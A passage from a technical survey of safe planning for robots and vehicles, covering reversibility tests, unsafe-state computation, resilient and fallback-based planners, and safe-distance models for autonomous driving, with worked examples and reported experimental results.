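| Return guaranteed at a finite worst-case cost | 383 | 383 |
| Return guaranteed, but the policy found contains a loop | 506 | 2 |
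| Return possible, no guarantee found | 11 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 | 577 |

With each action costing 1, the finite worst-case costs of returning had a median of 1 and a maximum of 2. The benchmarks thus contain few actions with a high but finite recovery cost, where a budget would be most informative. The costs were also artificial. When Canonaco and colleagues assigned higher costs to actions that involve more variables, the mean best-case cost rose from 4.5 to 17.2, but every action kept its classification. They recommend that real applications use costs that reflect time, resources, risk or the user's effort.

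Most of the unclassified actions, like turning the oven dial, change a variable their precondition doesn't mention. Such an action cannot have a single strong reverse policy for all states, but the robot may still be able to undo it in many of them. For the remaining actions, the planner searched only for recoveries confined to the variables in the precondition. A more efficient recovery, or one without a loop, may exist outside that search.

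Both tests were fast enough to run in advance, averaging 46 milliseconds per action for the weak test and about 4 seconds for the strong test on a laptop. An even simpler test can rule out a proposed budget k. The robot must at least make the action's precondition true again to return to its original state, so if a lower bound on the cost of doing that exceeds k, the action cannot be reversed within k. With all costs equal to 1, this test ruled out reversal for 788 of 1,178 actions at k = 1, but for only 64 at k = 10.

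### Errors and omissions in the model

If the designer of the airing example forgot that windows can break, the planner would wrongly certify airing the room as strongly reversible. Smaller omissions can also matter. The software behind the 2024 benchmark results left out outcomes in which an action changes nothing, and Canonaco and colleagues put them back because they can create recovery loops.

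Omissions from a model can also make a planner too cautious. Daum and colleagues examined a model of 35 operations in Amazon's cloud computing service. An earlier tool had wrongly classified starting a virtual machine as impossible to undo, because the model didn't state that a stopped machine has no network address. The tool therefore also checked states that never occur. Daum and colleagues' method derives many such facts from the model automatically.

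Time and used-up material are harder to handle, because designers often leave them out of the model on purpose. In the version of ZenoTravel that Daum and colleagues tested, the planner can undo a flight by refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. The model treats the state as fully restored because the aircraft is in its original city with its original fuel level, but the aircraft has burned the fuel for two flights and the passengers have lost hours. Adding a clock to the state would not help, because every action that takes time would then be irreversible. It makes more sense to count lost time and fuel as costs, as Canonaco and colleagues' method allows. But if the supply is limited, the state has to include what is left, because a robot with enough gas for one more attempt at tempering cannot rely on a policy that may need five attempts.

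Undo times also add up over a run. A robot that accepts any action it can undo within five minutes may take twenty such actions and then need up to 100 minutes to return to its starting point. To limit the total time needed to undo a task, it would have to keep a running total of those times.

### Breaking eggs

Making an omelette, like cooking a steak to medium, requires an irreversible step, because no plan can put a broken egg back in its shell. Such steps are common in practical tasks. Daum and colleagues' planner proved that every action they tested for making or serving sandwiches, or for cutting boards into small or medium pieces, failed even the looser test of rectifiability in at least one state.

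If the kitchen robot asked a person before each irreversible action, it would ask before breaking every egg. The person could approve the recipe once instead, but an egg could still land on the floor rather than in the bowl. Neither outcome can be undone, but if it was the last egg, the robot can still make an omelette only if the egg is in the bowl. To tell the outcomes apart, the planner has to check whether the goal is still reachable from each one.

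## Finding the states from which failure can still be avoided

To check whether the goal is still reachable from a state, a planner only has to find one plan that reaches the goal. Checking whether the robot can still avoid a failure is harder, because the robot must be able to avoid it however its actions turn out. If the model is small enough to list every state, a planner can check all the states at once by working backwards from the failures.

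### Working backwards

A delivery robot has to take a parcel from a depot to an office without falling down a staircase. One route crosses a wet landing at the top of the stairs, where the robot may slide and cannot stand still. The model has eight states, and each line lists an action with all its possible outcomes:

```
depot       drive      -> corridor
corridor    lift       -> office, or corridor (lift full)
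            back       -> depot
            left door  -> storeroom
            right door -> annex
storeroom   wait       -> storeroom
annex       wait       -> annex
            leave      -> landing
landing     cross      -> office, or edge
            return     -> annex, or edge
edge        reverse    -> landing, or fallen
fallen      wait       -> fallen
office      wait       -> office
```

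Both doors off the corridor lock behind the robot. The planner builds the set U of unsafe states in three steps:

1. Put every failure state into U.
2. Add every state in which each available action may lead into U.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

At the start, U contains only "fallen". The first round adds the edge of the stairs, because the only action there may end in a fall. The second round adds the landing, where neither action leads straight to a fall but both may lead to the edge. The third round leaves out the annex, because the robot can wait there indefinitely. This round adds no states, so the computation ends with U = {fallen, edge, landing}.

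The other five states form the largest safe set. Each has an action whose outcomes all stay in the set, since otherwise the planner would have added the state to U. A robot that takes only such actions never falls, and it has to give up only one action, leaving the annex.

The same procedure is common in the theory of games on graphs, where an opponent picks the outcome of each action. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls U the *attractor* of the bad states. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls a safe set *closed* for the opponent, meaning that the opponent cannot force the robot out of it. *Games on Graphs* (2024) points out that avoiding a set and reaching it are the two players' goals in the same game. From every state, one of the two players can therefore always win.

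The computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions if the planner avoids rescanning every state in each round. In Schmalz and Jain's version, the planner processes each unsafe state once and marks the actions that may lead to it. Once every action available in a state is marked, that state is unsafe too.

### Adding the goal

The safe set includes the storeroom and the annex, where the robot could wait forever with its parcel. To find the states from which it can deliver the parcel without risking a fall, the planner starts with the safe set and repeats two steps until the set stops shrinking:

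1. Forbid every action that may lead out of the set.
2. Remove every state from which the remaining actions cannot lead to the goal.

In the first pass, the planner forbids leaving the annex. The annex and the storeroom then have no route to the office, so the planner removes both from the set. In the second pass, it forbids using the two doors off the corridor, because they now lead out of the set. The lift is still available, and the set stops shrinking with the depot, corridor and office left in it.

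The storeroom is a dead end. From the annex, a robot could still reach the office if it were lucky enough to cross the landing safely. But it might fall while crossing, so the annex is not in the second set.

### Ordering the guarantees

The second set assumes fairness, meaning that the lift may be full any number of times but not forever. Without that assumption, only the office would qualify. The guarantees below are ordered from the strongest assurance about the goal to no assurance about it.

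| Guarantee | What the policy promises | States in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and safety in every case | It reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps and never fails | Office |
| Goal eventually, with safety | It never fails, and it reaches the goal if outcomes are fair | Depot, corridor, office |
| Goal with a stated probability, here 90% | It reaches the goal in at least 90% of runs | Depot, corridor, office, annex, landing |
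| Safety only | It never fails, but may never reach the goal | Depot, corridor, office, annex, storeroom |

Planning researchers call a policy with the strongest guarantee a *strong plan*. The strong cyclic plans described earlier provide the second-strongest guarantee. If every outcome has a fixed probability, a strong cyclic plan reaches the goal with probability 1, so it also meets any lower probability target.

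In the third row, crossing the landing works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot to the edge, and reversing from the edge works half the time. The chance x of reaching the office from the landing is therefore x = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × x, which gives about 95%. In the other 5% of runs, the robot falls.

A probability target therefore doesn't include safety unless the designer sets a separate limit on failures. In the annex, the robot can have a 95% chance of delivering the parcel or be certain never to fall, but no policy achieves both.

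### Deciding one state at a time

Few practical models are small enough for the backward computation. Schmalz and Jain tested problems with up to 80 whole-number variables bounded by 70, which gives up to about 10¹⁴⁷ states if each variable can take 70 values. The backward computation ran out of memory while still listing the failure states. Binary decision diagrams, which can store a large set of states as a compact formula, held the failure states but grew too large after a few rounds.

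Some models allow a different kind of compression. *FONDANT* (2026) uses models in which actions and goals can require facts to be true, but never to be false. If the robot can reach the goal from one state, it can therefore also reach it from any state where the same facts and others are true. A planner needs to store only the smallest states from which the robot can reach the goal. These states form an antichain.

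Often a designer needs to know about only a few states. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, test learned policies. They look for runs that end in failure, then find the *fault*, the step at which the policy, in a safe state, chose an action that could lead to an unsafe one. If a learned policy sends the delivery robot through the right-hand door, out of the annex and down the stairs, the fault is leaving the annex. Going through the door was also a mistake, because the robot lost its safe route to the office, but it could still have avoided the fall.

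To find a fault, the tester must decide whether each state along the run is safe. Jain and colleagues' algorithm, TarjanSafe, starts from one state, tries an action and follows its outcomes. If it finds a loop without unsafe states, it accepts the loop as safe. When it guesses the right actions, it examines only the states that one small safe policy visits. But it doesn't record a state as safe until it has finished the whole loop, so it may explore the same states again along every path. Schmalz and Jain constructed problems with d layers, 2d + 2 states and 2ᵈ paths to show how much repeated work this can cause. With 30 layers, TarjanSafe would have to follow over a billion paths through 62 states.

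Their own algorithm, iPI, also starts with a guess but visits each state at most once per pass. If every action in a state may lead to a state already known to be unsafe, iPI permanently marks that state as unsafe and tries another action in an earlier state. It stops when a pass finds no unsafe state or when it has marked the starting state. Each pass before the last marks at least one new state, so there can be no more passes than states.

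| Algorithm | Work in the best case, if a safe policy exists | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward computation | Number of failure states | Number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | Size of the smallest safe policy | Exponential in the size of the model |
| iPI | Size of the smallest safe policy | Transitions × states |

Schmalz and Jain trained neural networks on planning and control problems, such as delivering packages and balancing a pendulum, and used both algorithms to check whether states that the networks might reach were safe. iPI decided almost all of them within a second. Across all problems combined, the algorithms did not differ significantly.

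The exception was a new problem based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly past obstacles forever. iPI's advantage grew exponentially with the size of the problem when the state being checked was safe, but the two algorithms took about the same time when it was unsafe. Schmalz and Jain designed this problem to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, so it doesn't indicate how often the weakness matters.

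### Keeping a way out during the search

A moving robot may have to choose its next action before its planner has found a complete route to the goal. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to mark some states as safe, ideally states from which the goal is still reachable. The marked states are those in which the car is standing still, in their racing simulation, or the robot is in a shelter that moving obstacles cannot enter, in their traffic simulation.

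The SafeRTS planner alternates between two searches. The first looks for promising states on the way to the goal. The second takes the most promising state found so far and tries to find a path from there to a safe state. Each search starts with a budget of ten states, which doubles whenever the second search fails, so that the planner doesn't spend long on a state with no path to safety. The robot then moves only to states with a known path to safety, which serves as its fallback. If there are none, it stays where it is, if it can.

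Cserna and colleagues tested SafeRTS on 100 random traffic grids and on 75 starting positions on three racetracks. SafeRTS reached the goal every time, while a standard real-time planner often crashed, even when it could examine 1,000 states per action. A version of that planner modified to note any safe states it happened to find did better but was still unreliable.

SafeRTS also provably always reaches the goal under certain conditions. The start and the goal must be safe, the robot must be able to remain in any safe state, and the goal must be reachable from every safe state, among other conditions. The proof covers a version of SafeRTS that moves from one safe state to another. The experiments used a version that may stop between safe states with a fallback in reserve, because it performed slightly better. Some traffic runs also started outside a safe state. The proof therefore does not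 guarantee the perfect score seen in the experiments.

Cserna and colleagues prove that no real-time planner can succeed on every problem. Their example is a fork in a one-way road, where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. The branches look identical for their first k + 1 states, where k is the number of states the planner can examine before it has to choose, so whichever branch it picks, the goal could be on the other.

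### Crossing dangerous stretches

A robot sometimes has to pass through states where an outside event could destroy it. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) uses the example of an underwater vehicle that collects samples where ships pass. The paper calls a state safe if outside events alone can never turn it into a dead end, such as the vehicle's destruction in a collision. The vehicle is safe in a place no ship can enter, but not in a shipping lane.

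Their method allows replanning only in safe states. To get from one safe state to the next, the vehicle needs a *robust plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever the ships do. The planner checks this by tracking every fact that events could have changed by each step. In one of their examples, the vehicle can clear a lane in five steps and the nearest ship needs eight to block it, so the vehicle goes ahead. At another lane, the ship is too close, and the vehicle finds a robust plan that passes behind it. If the vehicle had found no such plan, it would have waited.

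Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with three others on six underwater problems and six problems from a computer game in which a character crosses platforms that shrink and vanish. They ran each method 100 times on each problem. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | Underwater vehicle | Vanishing platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 73.5% | 13.2% |
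| Replan after every event | 68.8% | 7.8% |
| Head for a safe state when danger is near | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| Replan only in safe states | 100% | 100% |

Replanning more often lowered the success rate on average. A new plan that ignores the ships is no safer than the old one. Chrpa and colleagues also tried a planner that looks for strong cyclic plans. Within half an hour, it solved only the smallest underwater problem, which took about 16 minutes. Many events can happen at the same time, so the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of events.

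The method may leave the robot waiting forever. For example, no robust plan can cross three vanishing platforms in a row, because the third may disappear while the character is standing on it. A policy that reacts to events could cross them by waiting on the first platform until the others are large enough, and stepping back if the first one shrinks too far.

*On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*, by Chrpa, Pilát and Med, addresses this problem for dangers that come and go. Suppose a ship wanders up and down the middle column of a three-by-three grid. A vehicle can never safely cross through the centre, because the ship is always there or one cell away. It can safely cross along the bottom row when the ship is at the top. Each route contains one dangerous cell, so a planner that only limits the number of consecutive dangerous steps cannot distinguish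 between them.

The newer planner accepts a crossing only if some arrangement of the ships would make it robust. It also checks that the ships' movements are reversible as long as the vehicle keeps out of their way. Under a fairness assumption, a suitable arrangement then always recurs, so a vehicle that waits for one eventually reaches its goal.

The newer planner succeeded on all 16 new problems, the older method on five, and a planner that looks for policies covering every outcome on two. The older method found no plan for three problems and got stuck on eight. But Chrpa and colleagues chose only problems that the newer planner could solve, and they ran the older method without its ability to look for detours. The newer planner can also make a robot wait a long time. In one underwater problem, a plan of 29 actions took 136 steps on average because the vehicle spent the other steps waiting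 for the ships to move.

### Surviving a fixed number of failures

A designer may not know how an action could fail, but may be willing to assume that no more than a few actions will fail in one run. Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, look for plans that keep the goal reachable through up to K failures. They assume that a failed action changes nothing and that the robot never tries it again. A state is *0-resilient* if some plan leads from it to the goal, and a goal state is resilient for every K. Any other state is *K-resilient* if the robot has an action a such that:

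- if a succeeds, the new state is K-resilient;
- if a fails, the old state is (K − 1)-resilient without a.

A *K-resilient plan* passes only through K-resilient states. Aineto and colleagues give the example of a map with seven locations. From location F, the only way to the goal is by train. A single cancelled train would strand the traveller, so F is 0-resilient. Location D has a road and a railway to the goal, and another road to F. If both connections from D to the goal fail, the traveller can still go through F, so D is 2-resilient. A traveller who wants to be able to cope with two failures should therefore go through D, even if the route through F is shorter.

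Aineto and colleagues' algorithm, RESPLAN, finds an ordinary plan and then works through it from the end. At each step it assumes that the action fails and looks for another way to the goal. If there is none, it records the state as not resilient enough and looks for a plan that avoids it. They compared RESPLAN with two general planners for uncertain outcomes on 136 problems, with half an hour for each. The table shows how many resilient plans each planner found.

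| Failures to survive | RESPLAN | MyND | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All the plans that survive three or four failures came from 30 problems that Aineto and colleagues built with plenty of spare vehicles and equipment. For the 106 problems from planning competitions, RESPLAN found 56 plans that survive one failure, 12 that survive two and none that survive more. It is unclear how many of the other problems have no such plan, because the planners could rule one out in only a few cases.

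Because the method assumes that failed actions do no damage, a plan can be 4-resilient and still be ruined by one bad saw cut.

### A stated chance of success

Robots often have to act without knowing exactly where they or the obstacles are. A *full conditional plan* covers every series of observations the robot might make, but computing one can take too long. In *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, Wang, Newaz and colleagues (2021) therefore compute a plan that covers only some of the observations. If the robot observes something else, it has to replan.

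The designer sets a limit δ on the probability that the robot will have to replan. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of failing to reach the goal is then at most δ. The robot can fail only after an observation that the plan doesn't cover, which forces it to replan, so the bound holds even if replanning never works. The planner also checks that the robot would still meet its safety requirement after any observation the plan leaves out.

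Wang and colleagues mention driving and robot chefs as cases where an action may be hard or impossible to reverse. To imitate such cases, they simulated a kitchen robot that could not move north and had to fetch a cup without hitting obstacles in uncertain positions. If the robot moved south into a spot with obstacles to the east, south and west, it could not get out.

With full conditional plans, the robot always succeeded. With the limit δ set to 0.9, it failed in at most 30% of runs, far fewer than the limit allowed, and it met the safety requirement even when it failed. Raising the limit also made planning much faster. In the version of the kitchen where the robot could move in all four directions, the planner could compute full plans within half an hour for at most four obstacles. With δ = 0.1, it solved a problem with five obstacles in about nine minutes, and with δ = 0.9 it could handle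 seven.

A trial with a real robot in an office showed the same trade-off. With δ = 0.9, the robot detected no obstacle to the south, drove that way and got stuck between two obstacles and a wall, though it didn't hit anything. With δ = 0.1, it first moved west to get a better view, then reached the table and picked up the can it was sent to fetch.

The safety requirement limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, but not over the whole run, so small risks can add up when the run is long.

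### Exploring with a way back

All these methods start with a model of the surroundings, but a robot in an unknown building cannot compute in advance which doors will lock behind it. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin, 2018) describes a method that lets a robot explore only along paths from which it can still return to its starting point or reach the goal through space it has already seen to be free.

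The planner builds a network of states that the robot can safely reach from its starting point. It marks the states in this network from which it has found a safe path back or a path to the goal. The robot travels only through marked states. Each trip can reveal more free space, which lets the planner extend the network. A state never loses its mark, because the method assumes that nothing in the surroundings moves and that the sensors make no errors.

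The planner also needs a model of how the robot moves, with a known bound on disturbances such as wind. Under these assumptions, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues prove that the robot never collides with anything and that, if it could safely reach the goal at the start, it always still can. If the robot can find the goal while always keeping a way out, it will eventually do so with probability 1, though the proof doesn't limit how long this takes.

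Fridovich-Keil and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulation of a small drone that flies at constant speed and cannot stop. The goal was straight ahead, but the direct route ended in a passage that was just beyond the range of the sensors and too narrow to turn round in. The drone first flew small loops near its starting point, then explored further and reached the goal by a longer route. The researchers expect that many standard planners would have flown into the passage and crashed, but they didn't run any for comparison.

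The guarantee that the robot will find the goal doesn't cover goals it can reach only by giving up its way back before it has seen the rest of the route. Without a map, the delivery robot would never go through the left-hand door, which locks behind it. That keeps it out of the storeroom, but if the office were behind that door, the robot would never find it.

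## Committing to a manoeuvre in traffic

A car in traffic has less time to decide than a robot exploring a building, which can usually stop at a door while its planner decides whether to go through. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres in half a second, and the vehicles around it keep moving while it decides. Before the car starts a manoeuvre, its planner has to work out how the car could abandon it and how long that option will last.

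### When a collision becomes inevitable

Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term *inevitable collision state* for a state from which a robot will eventually collide, no matter what it does. The car in the earlier example, 20 metres from a wall with no room to swerve, was in such a state.

The 25 metres given there for braking from 20 metres per second does not include the car's reaction time. If the brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds, the car first travels 10 metres at full speed, so it needs 35 metres to stop. If it detects a wall 30 metres ahead, only 20 metres remain when braking begins. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) = √80, or about 9 metres per second. If the car can only brake, it was already in an inevitable collision state when it detected the wall.

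The car may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is a parked van, the car would clear it by moving 2 metres sideways, and the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The move takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 18 metres. Including the distance travelled during the delay, the car needs 28 metres, just less than the 30 available. It then needs about 2 more metres of width to stop moving sideways. If another vehicle is in that space, the car cannot avoid a collision.

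Whether a collision is inevitable therefore depends on what other road users do next, which the car doesn't know. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) work out afterwards whether a collision was inevitable in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*. For each moment before a crash, they search for a path that would have avoided the other vehicles, given where those vehicles actually went. If no such path exists, the collision was already unavoidable. The method assumes that the other drivers would not have reacted differently within the few seconds it examines.

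Yan and colleagues used this method to compare three warning metrics in simulated traffic. The simplest, *time to collision*, assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction, and a common choice is to raise the alarm at 1.5 seconds. The car approaching the wall would then get the alarm 30 metres away, but it needs 35 metres to stop. The second metric, which assumes the worst behaviour from other vehicles, detected the largest share of the dangerous moments. The third, which assumes that other vehicles carry on as before while the car takes evasive action, was the most accurate overall.

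A car can be in an unsafe state without a collision being inevitable. For example, a car that follows another too closely is not guaranteed to avoid a crash, but it will crash only if the car in front brakes hard. The planner cannot predict whether that will happen, so it has to keep the car out of unsafe states.

### A plan that ends in a fallback

Planners for cars usually plan a few seconds ahead and replan as new sensor data arrive. A plan may avoid collisions for those few seconds but end with the car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, which leaves the planner with no safe way to continue.

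*Recursive feasibility* rules this out. A planner has this property if having a safe plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. A simple rule provides it:

1. Compute a new plan that ends in a fallback, such as braking to a stop in a place where the car can stay.
2. Check the whole plan, including the fallback, against every position that other road users could occupy.
3. Execute the new plan only if it passes the check. Otherwise continue with the old plan and, if no new plan passes in time, execute its fallback.

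The proof is by induction. Suppose the car starts with a checked plan, for example because it is parked. At each later step, it either switches to a new plan that passed the check or keeps the old one, which the planner has already checked to the end. Either way, it has a checked plan for the next step, so it always has one. So the planner can run out of time or fail to find a route without putting the car in danger.

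This proof requires that the car can remain safely where the fallback leaves it, because the check covers only a limited time. It also requires that the predictions behind the old plan allowed for everything other road users have done since. If a van has moved into a space that the planner assumed would stay free, the old fallback may lead the car into the van.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a planner that uses online learning to estimate where other vehicles could go and has controlled braking as one possible fallback. Learning can keep the predicted areas small, so the car doesn't have to leave as much room. But an estimate based on a driver's past behaviour may be too small when that driver does something new.

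### gatekeeper and the forest fire

*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) turns the rule into a module that sits between a robot's planner and its controls. The module simulates following the planner's route for a certain time and then switching to the fallback. It tries several switching times, longest first, and commits to the first plan that passes the check. If none passes, the robot keeps to the last committed plan. With ten switching times, the check took a median of 3.4 milliseconds.

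Agrawal and colleagues tested gatekeeper on a simulated helicopter that had to follow the edge of a spreading forest fire for 50 minutes, staying 100 metres away and flying at 15 metres per second. The helicopter received a new image of the fire only every ten seconds. It had no measurement of how fast each part was spreading, only an upper limit of 8 kilometres per hour. Its fallback was to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire could spread, because the fire could reach a hovering helicopter.

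| Method | Closest distance to the fire | Mean distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s |

FASTER, an earlier planner, kept the helicopter out of the fire but let the fire surround it. It planned only a limited time ahead and had no guarantee that a further plan would exist. The backup filter continuously blended the planner's commands with those of a fallback that always pointed away from the fire, so the helicopter flew too far out and too slowly. Agrawal and colleagues had to adapt both methods to a moving fire, so the comparison may not show either method at its best.

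In another simulation, a small drone flew through 15 corridors full of pillars. It reached the goal in 13 with gatekeeper and in 10 with a filter based on a standard optimization method. Some corridors may have had no safe route. In the five easiest, the drone always reached the goal with both methods, but it took longer with gatekeeper each time.

### Reachability-based trajectory design

*Reachability-based trajectory design* applies the same rule to cars and other ground robots, but does most of the computation in advance. In *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018) compute a *forward reachable set* for each manoeuvre in a family of possible ones. The set contains every position the robot's body might occupy during the manoeuvre, allowing for errors in following it. While driving, the robot only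 has to select a manoeuvre whose set touches no obstacle. Kousik and colleagues report that the method was safe in thousands of simulations and in dozens of trials with two small robots, which drove among stationary boxes at up to 1.5 metres per second.

*REFINE* (Liu, Shao et al., 2022) extended the method to a full-size car in moving traffic. Each plan is a change of speed, direction or lane, followed by braking to a stop. While the car carries out the current manoeuvre, the planner has three seconds to find the next plan. The car starts the braking part only if the planner fails.

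Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 drives of one kilometre on a three-lane road with up to 24 moving and 5 stationary vehicles. They placed the vehicles at random, so some roads may have been impassable.

| Planner | Reached the end | Stopped on the way | Crashed | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.5 s |
| Earlier version of the method | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0.05 s |
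| Fixed list of manoeuvres | 70% | 30% | 0% | 12.4 s |
| Model predictive control | 68% | 3% | 29% | 40.9 s |

REFINE's reachable sets were tighter than the earlier version's, so it rejected fewer safe manoeuvres and reached the end more often. A more precise setting raised its success rate to 84% but sometimes took longer than the three seconds allowed.

Model predictive control, which optimizes the car's controls over the next few seconds, was the only method that did not require each plan to end in a stop. That probably explains some of its crashes, but it also checked for collisions only at separate instants, and Liu and colleagues blame this for the crash they examine in detail. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from requiring a stop. The other vehicles kept their lane and speed throughout, so the experiment also didn't test how the planners respond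 to unexpected driving.

### Overtaking a lorry

A car travelling at 25 metres per second comes up behind a lorry doing 20 on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass, the car has to gain 50 metres on the lorry, counting the length of both vehicles and the gaps before and after. An oncoming car is approaching at 25 metres per second.

The overtaking car gains 5 metres on the lorry each second and must gain 50 metres to pass it, so passing takes 50/5 = 10 seconds. During that time, it and the oncoming car approach each other at 25 + 25 = 50 metres per second, so the manoeuvre needs 10 × 50 = 500 metres of clear road. If the oncoming car is only 450 metres away when the overtaking car pulls out, they meet after 9 seconds, when the overtaking car has gained only 45 of the 50 metres it needs.

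The fallback is to brake to 15 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, drop back and return to the lane behind the lorry. Suppose the car begins to brake t seconds after pulling out, when it has gained 5t metres:

- Braking takes 2 seconds. The car starts out 5 metres per second faster than the lorry and ends up 5 metres per second slower, so it neither gains nor loses ground overall.
- Dropping back 5t metres at 5 metres per second takes another t seconds.

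The attempt lasts 2t + 2 seconds. The overtaking car travels 25t metres before braking, 40 metres while braking and 15t metres while dropping back, for a total of 40t + 40 metres. The oncoming car travels 25 × (2t + 2) = 50t + 50 metres. Together they cover 90t + 90 metres. With 450 metres available, 90t + 90 ≤ 450, so the commitment point for this fallback is at t = 4 seconds.

Small changes to the assumptions alter these figures considerably:

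| Change | Clear road needed to pass | Last moment to abort with 450 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 m | 4.0 s |
| Oncoming car does 30 m/s | 550 m | 3.5 s |
| Brakes respond after 0.5 s | 500 m | 3.5 s |
| Wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s² | 500 m | 3.0 s |
| Lorry does 22 m/s | 833 m | 5.7 s |
| Car aborts by braking at 8 m/s² to 9 m/s | 500 m | 5.9 s |

A faster lorry is harder to pass but easier to drop behind. If the lorry driver brakes to help, passing becomes easier but dropping back becomes harder, so a car that is already aborting may stay stuck alongside. Every figure in the last column also assumes that the space behind the lorry stays free, but a following driver may have moved into it.

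The last row shows that a car can miss the commitment point of one fallback without being in an inevitable collision state. Gentle braking no longer works after 4 seconds, but hard braking still would.

This difference makes many safety filters overcautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with an older method, *model predictive shielding*, which checks only whether the robot could follow its planner for one more time step and then switch to the fallback. Suppose the overtaking car has 600 metres of clear road. It can finish the pass safely, but it can drop back safely only during the first 5.7 seconds. Model predictive shielding would make the car abandon the pass at that point.

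gatekeeper also considers switching later. If it looks far enough ahead, it finds that the car can finish passing and then slow down in its own lane, so it lets the car continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never overrides the planner where model predictive shielding would leave it alone, provided both use the same fallback. If gatekeeper looks only two seconds ahead, however, it also abandons the pass.

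A fallback can also let the driver begin overtaking before knowing that there is room to finish. Suppose the driver's view ends at a bend 450 metres away. An oncoming car could be just out of sight, so the driver cannot be sure of finishing. But the driver can pull out and watch the road for 4 seconds. Passing will then take another 6 seconds, so the driver can continue if 6 × 50 = 300 metres of empty road are visible ahead at that point. Otherwise the driver has to drop back at once.

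*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* uses plans of this kind at junctions where large vehicles block the view. Its planner optimizes for the likely case, in which visible vehicles behave as it predicts and no hidden vehicle appears, but keeps a fallback for the other cases. The planner adjusts only the car's speed, so it would not plan overtaking.

### Safe distances and responsibility

Even a perfect planner cannot guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on all sides, cannot avoid a collision if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as formulas.

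Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted rules with provable properties because testing alone would take too long. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the testing again.

The best-known formula gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

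d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

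Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one behind the other, when the front car brakes at B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 metres per second squared during its response time of ρ = 0.5 seconds, then brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance between them is about 29 metres.

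If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must make the *proper response*, which is to brake by at least b, once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Another induction proves that it never hits the front car. Whenever the gap shrinks to the safe distance, there is just enough room left for the proper response, so the car can always fall back on braking. It can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, which keeps the computation manageable in dense traffic.

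Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model assumes that two cars driving towards each other will both brake, and that the one on the wrong side of the road will brake harder. If the overtaking car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the oncoming car at 3, with the same response time and acceleration as before, the safe distance is about 206 metres. If the overtaking car pulls out with 450 metres available, the gap shrinks to that distance after 4.9 seconds, nearly a second after its last chance to drop back by braking gently. The model allows this because it assumes the oncoming driver will brake, whereas the overtaking calculation assumed the oncoming car would keep its speed.

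REFINE uses a simpler definition, in which a car is *not at fault* if it is stopped or if it never collides with anything while it is moving. The car is therefore not at fault if another vehicle hits it after it has stopped.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these guarantees depend on what the designer assumes other drivers might do. A car in the next lane travelling at 20 metres per second will be 60 metres further on in three seconds if it keeps its speed. If it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared or brake at up to 8, it could be anywhere from 25 to 69 metres further on. A planner that keeps this whole stretch free has fewer manoeuvres to choose from, but its guarantee still holds if the other driver brakes.

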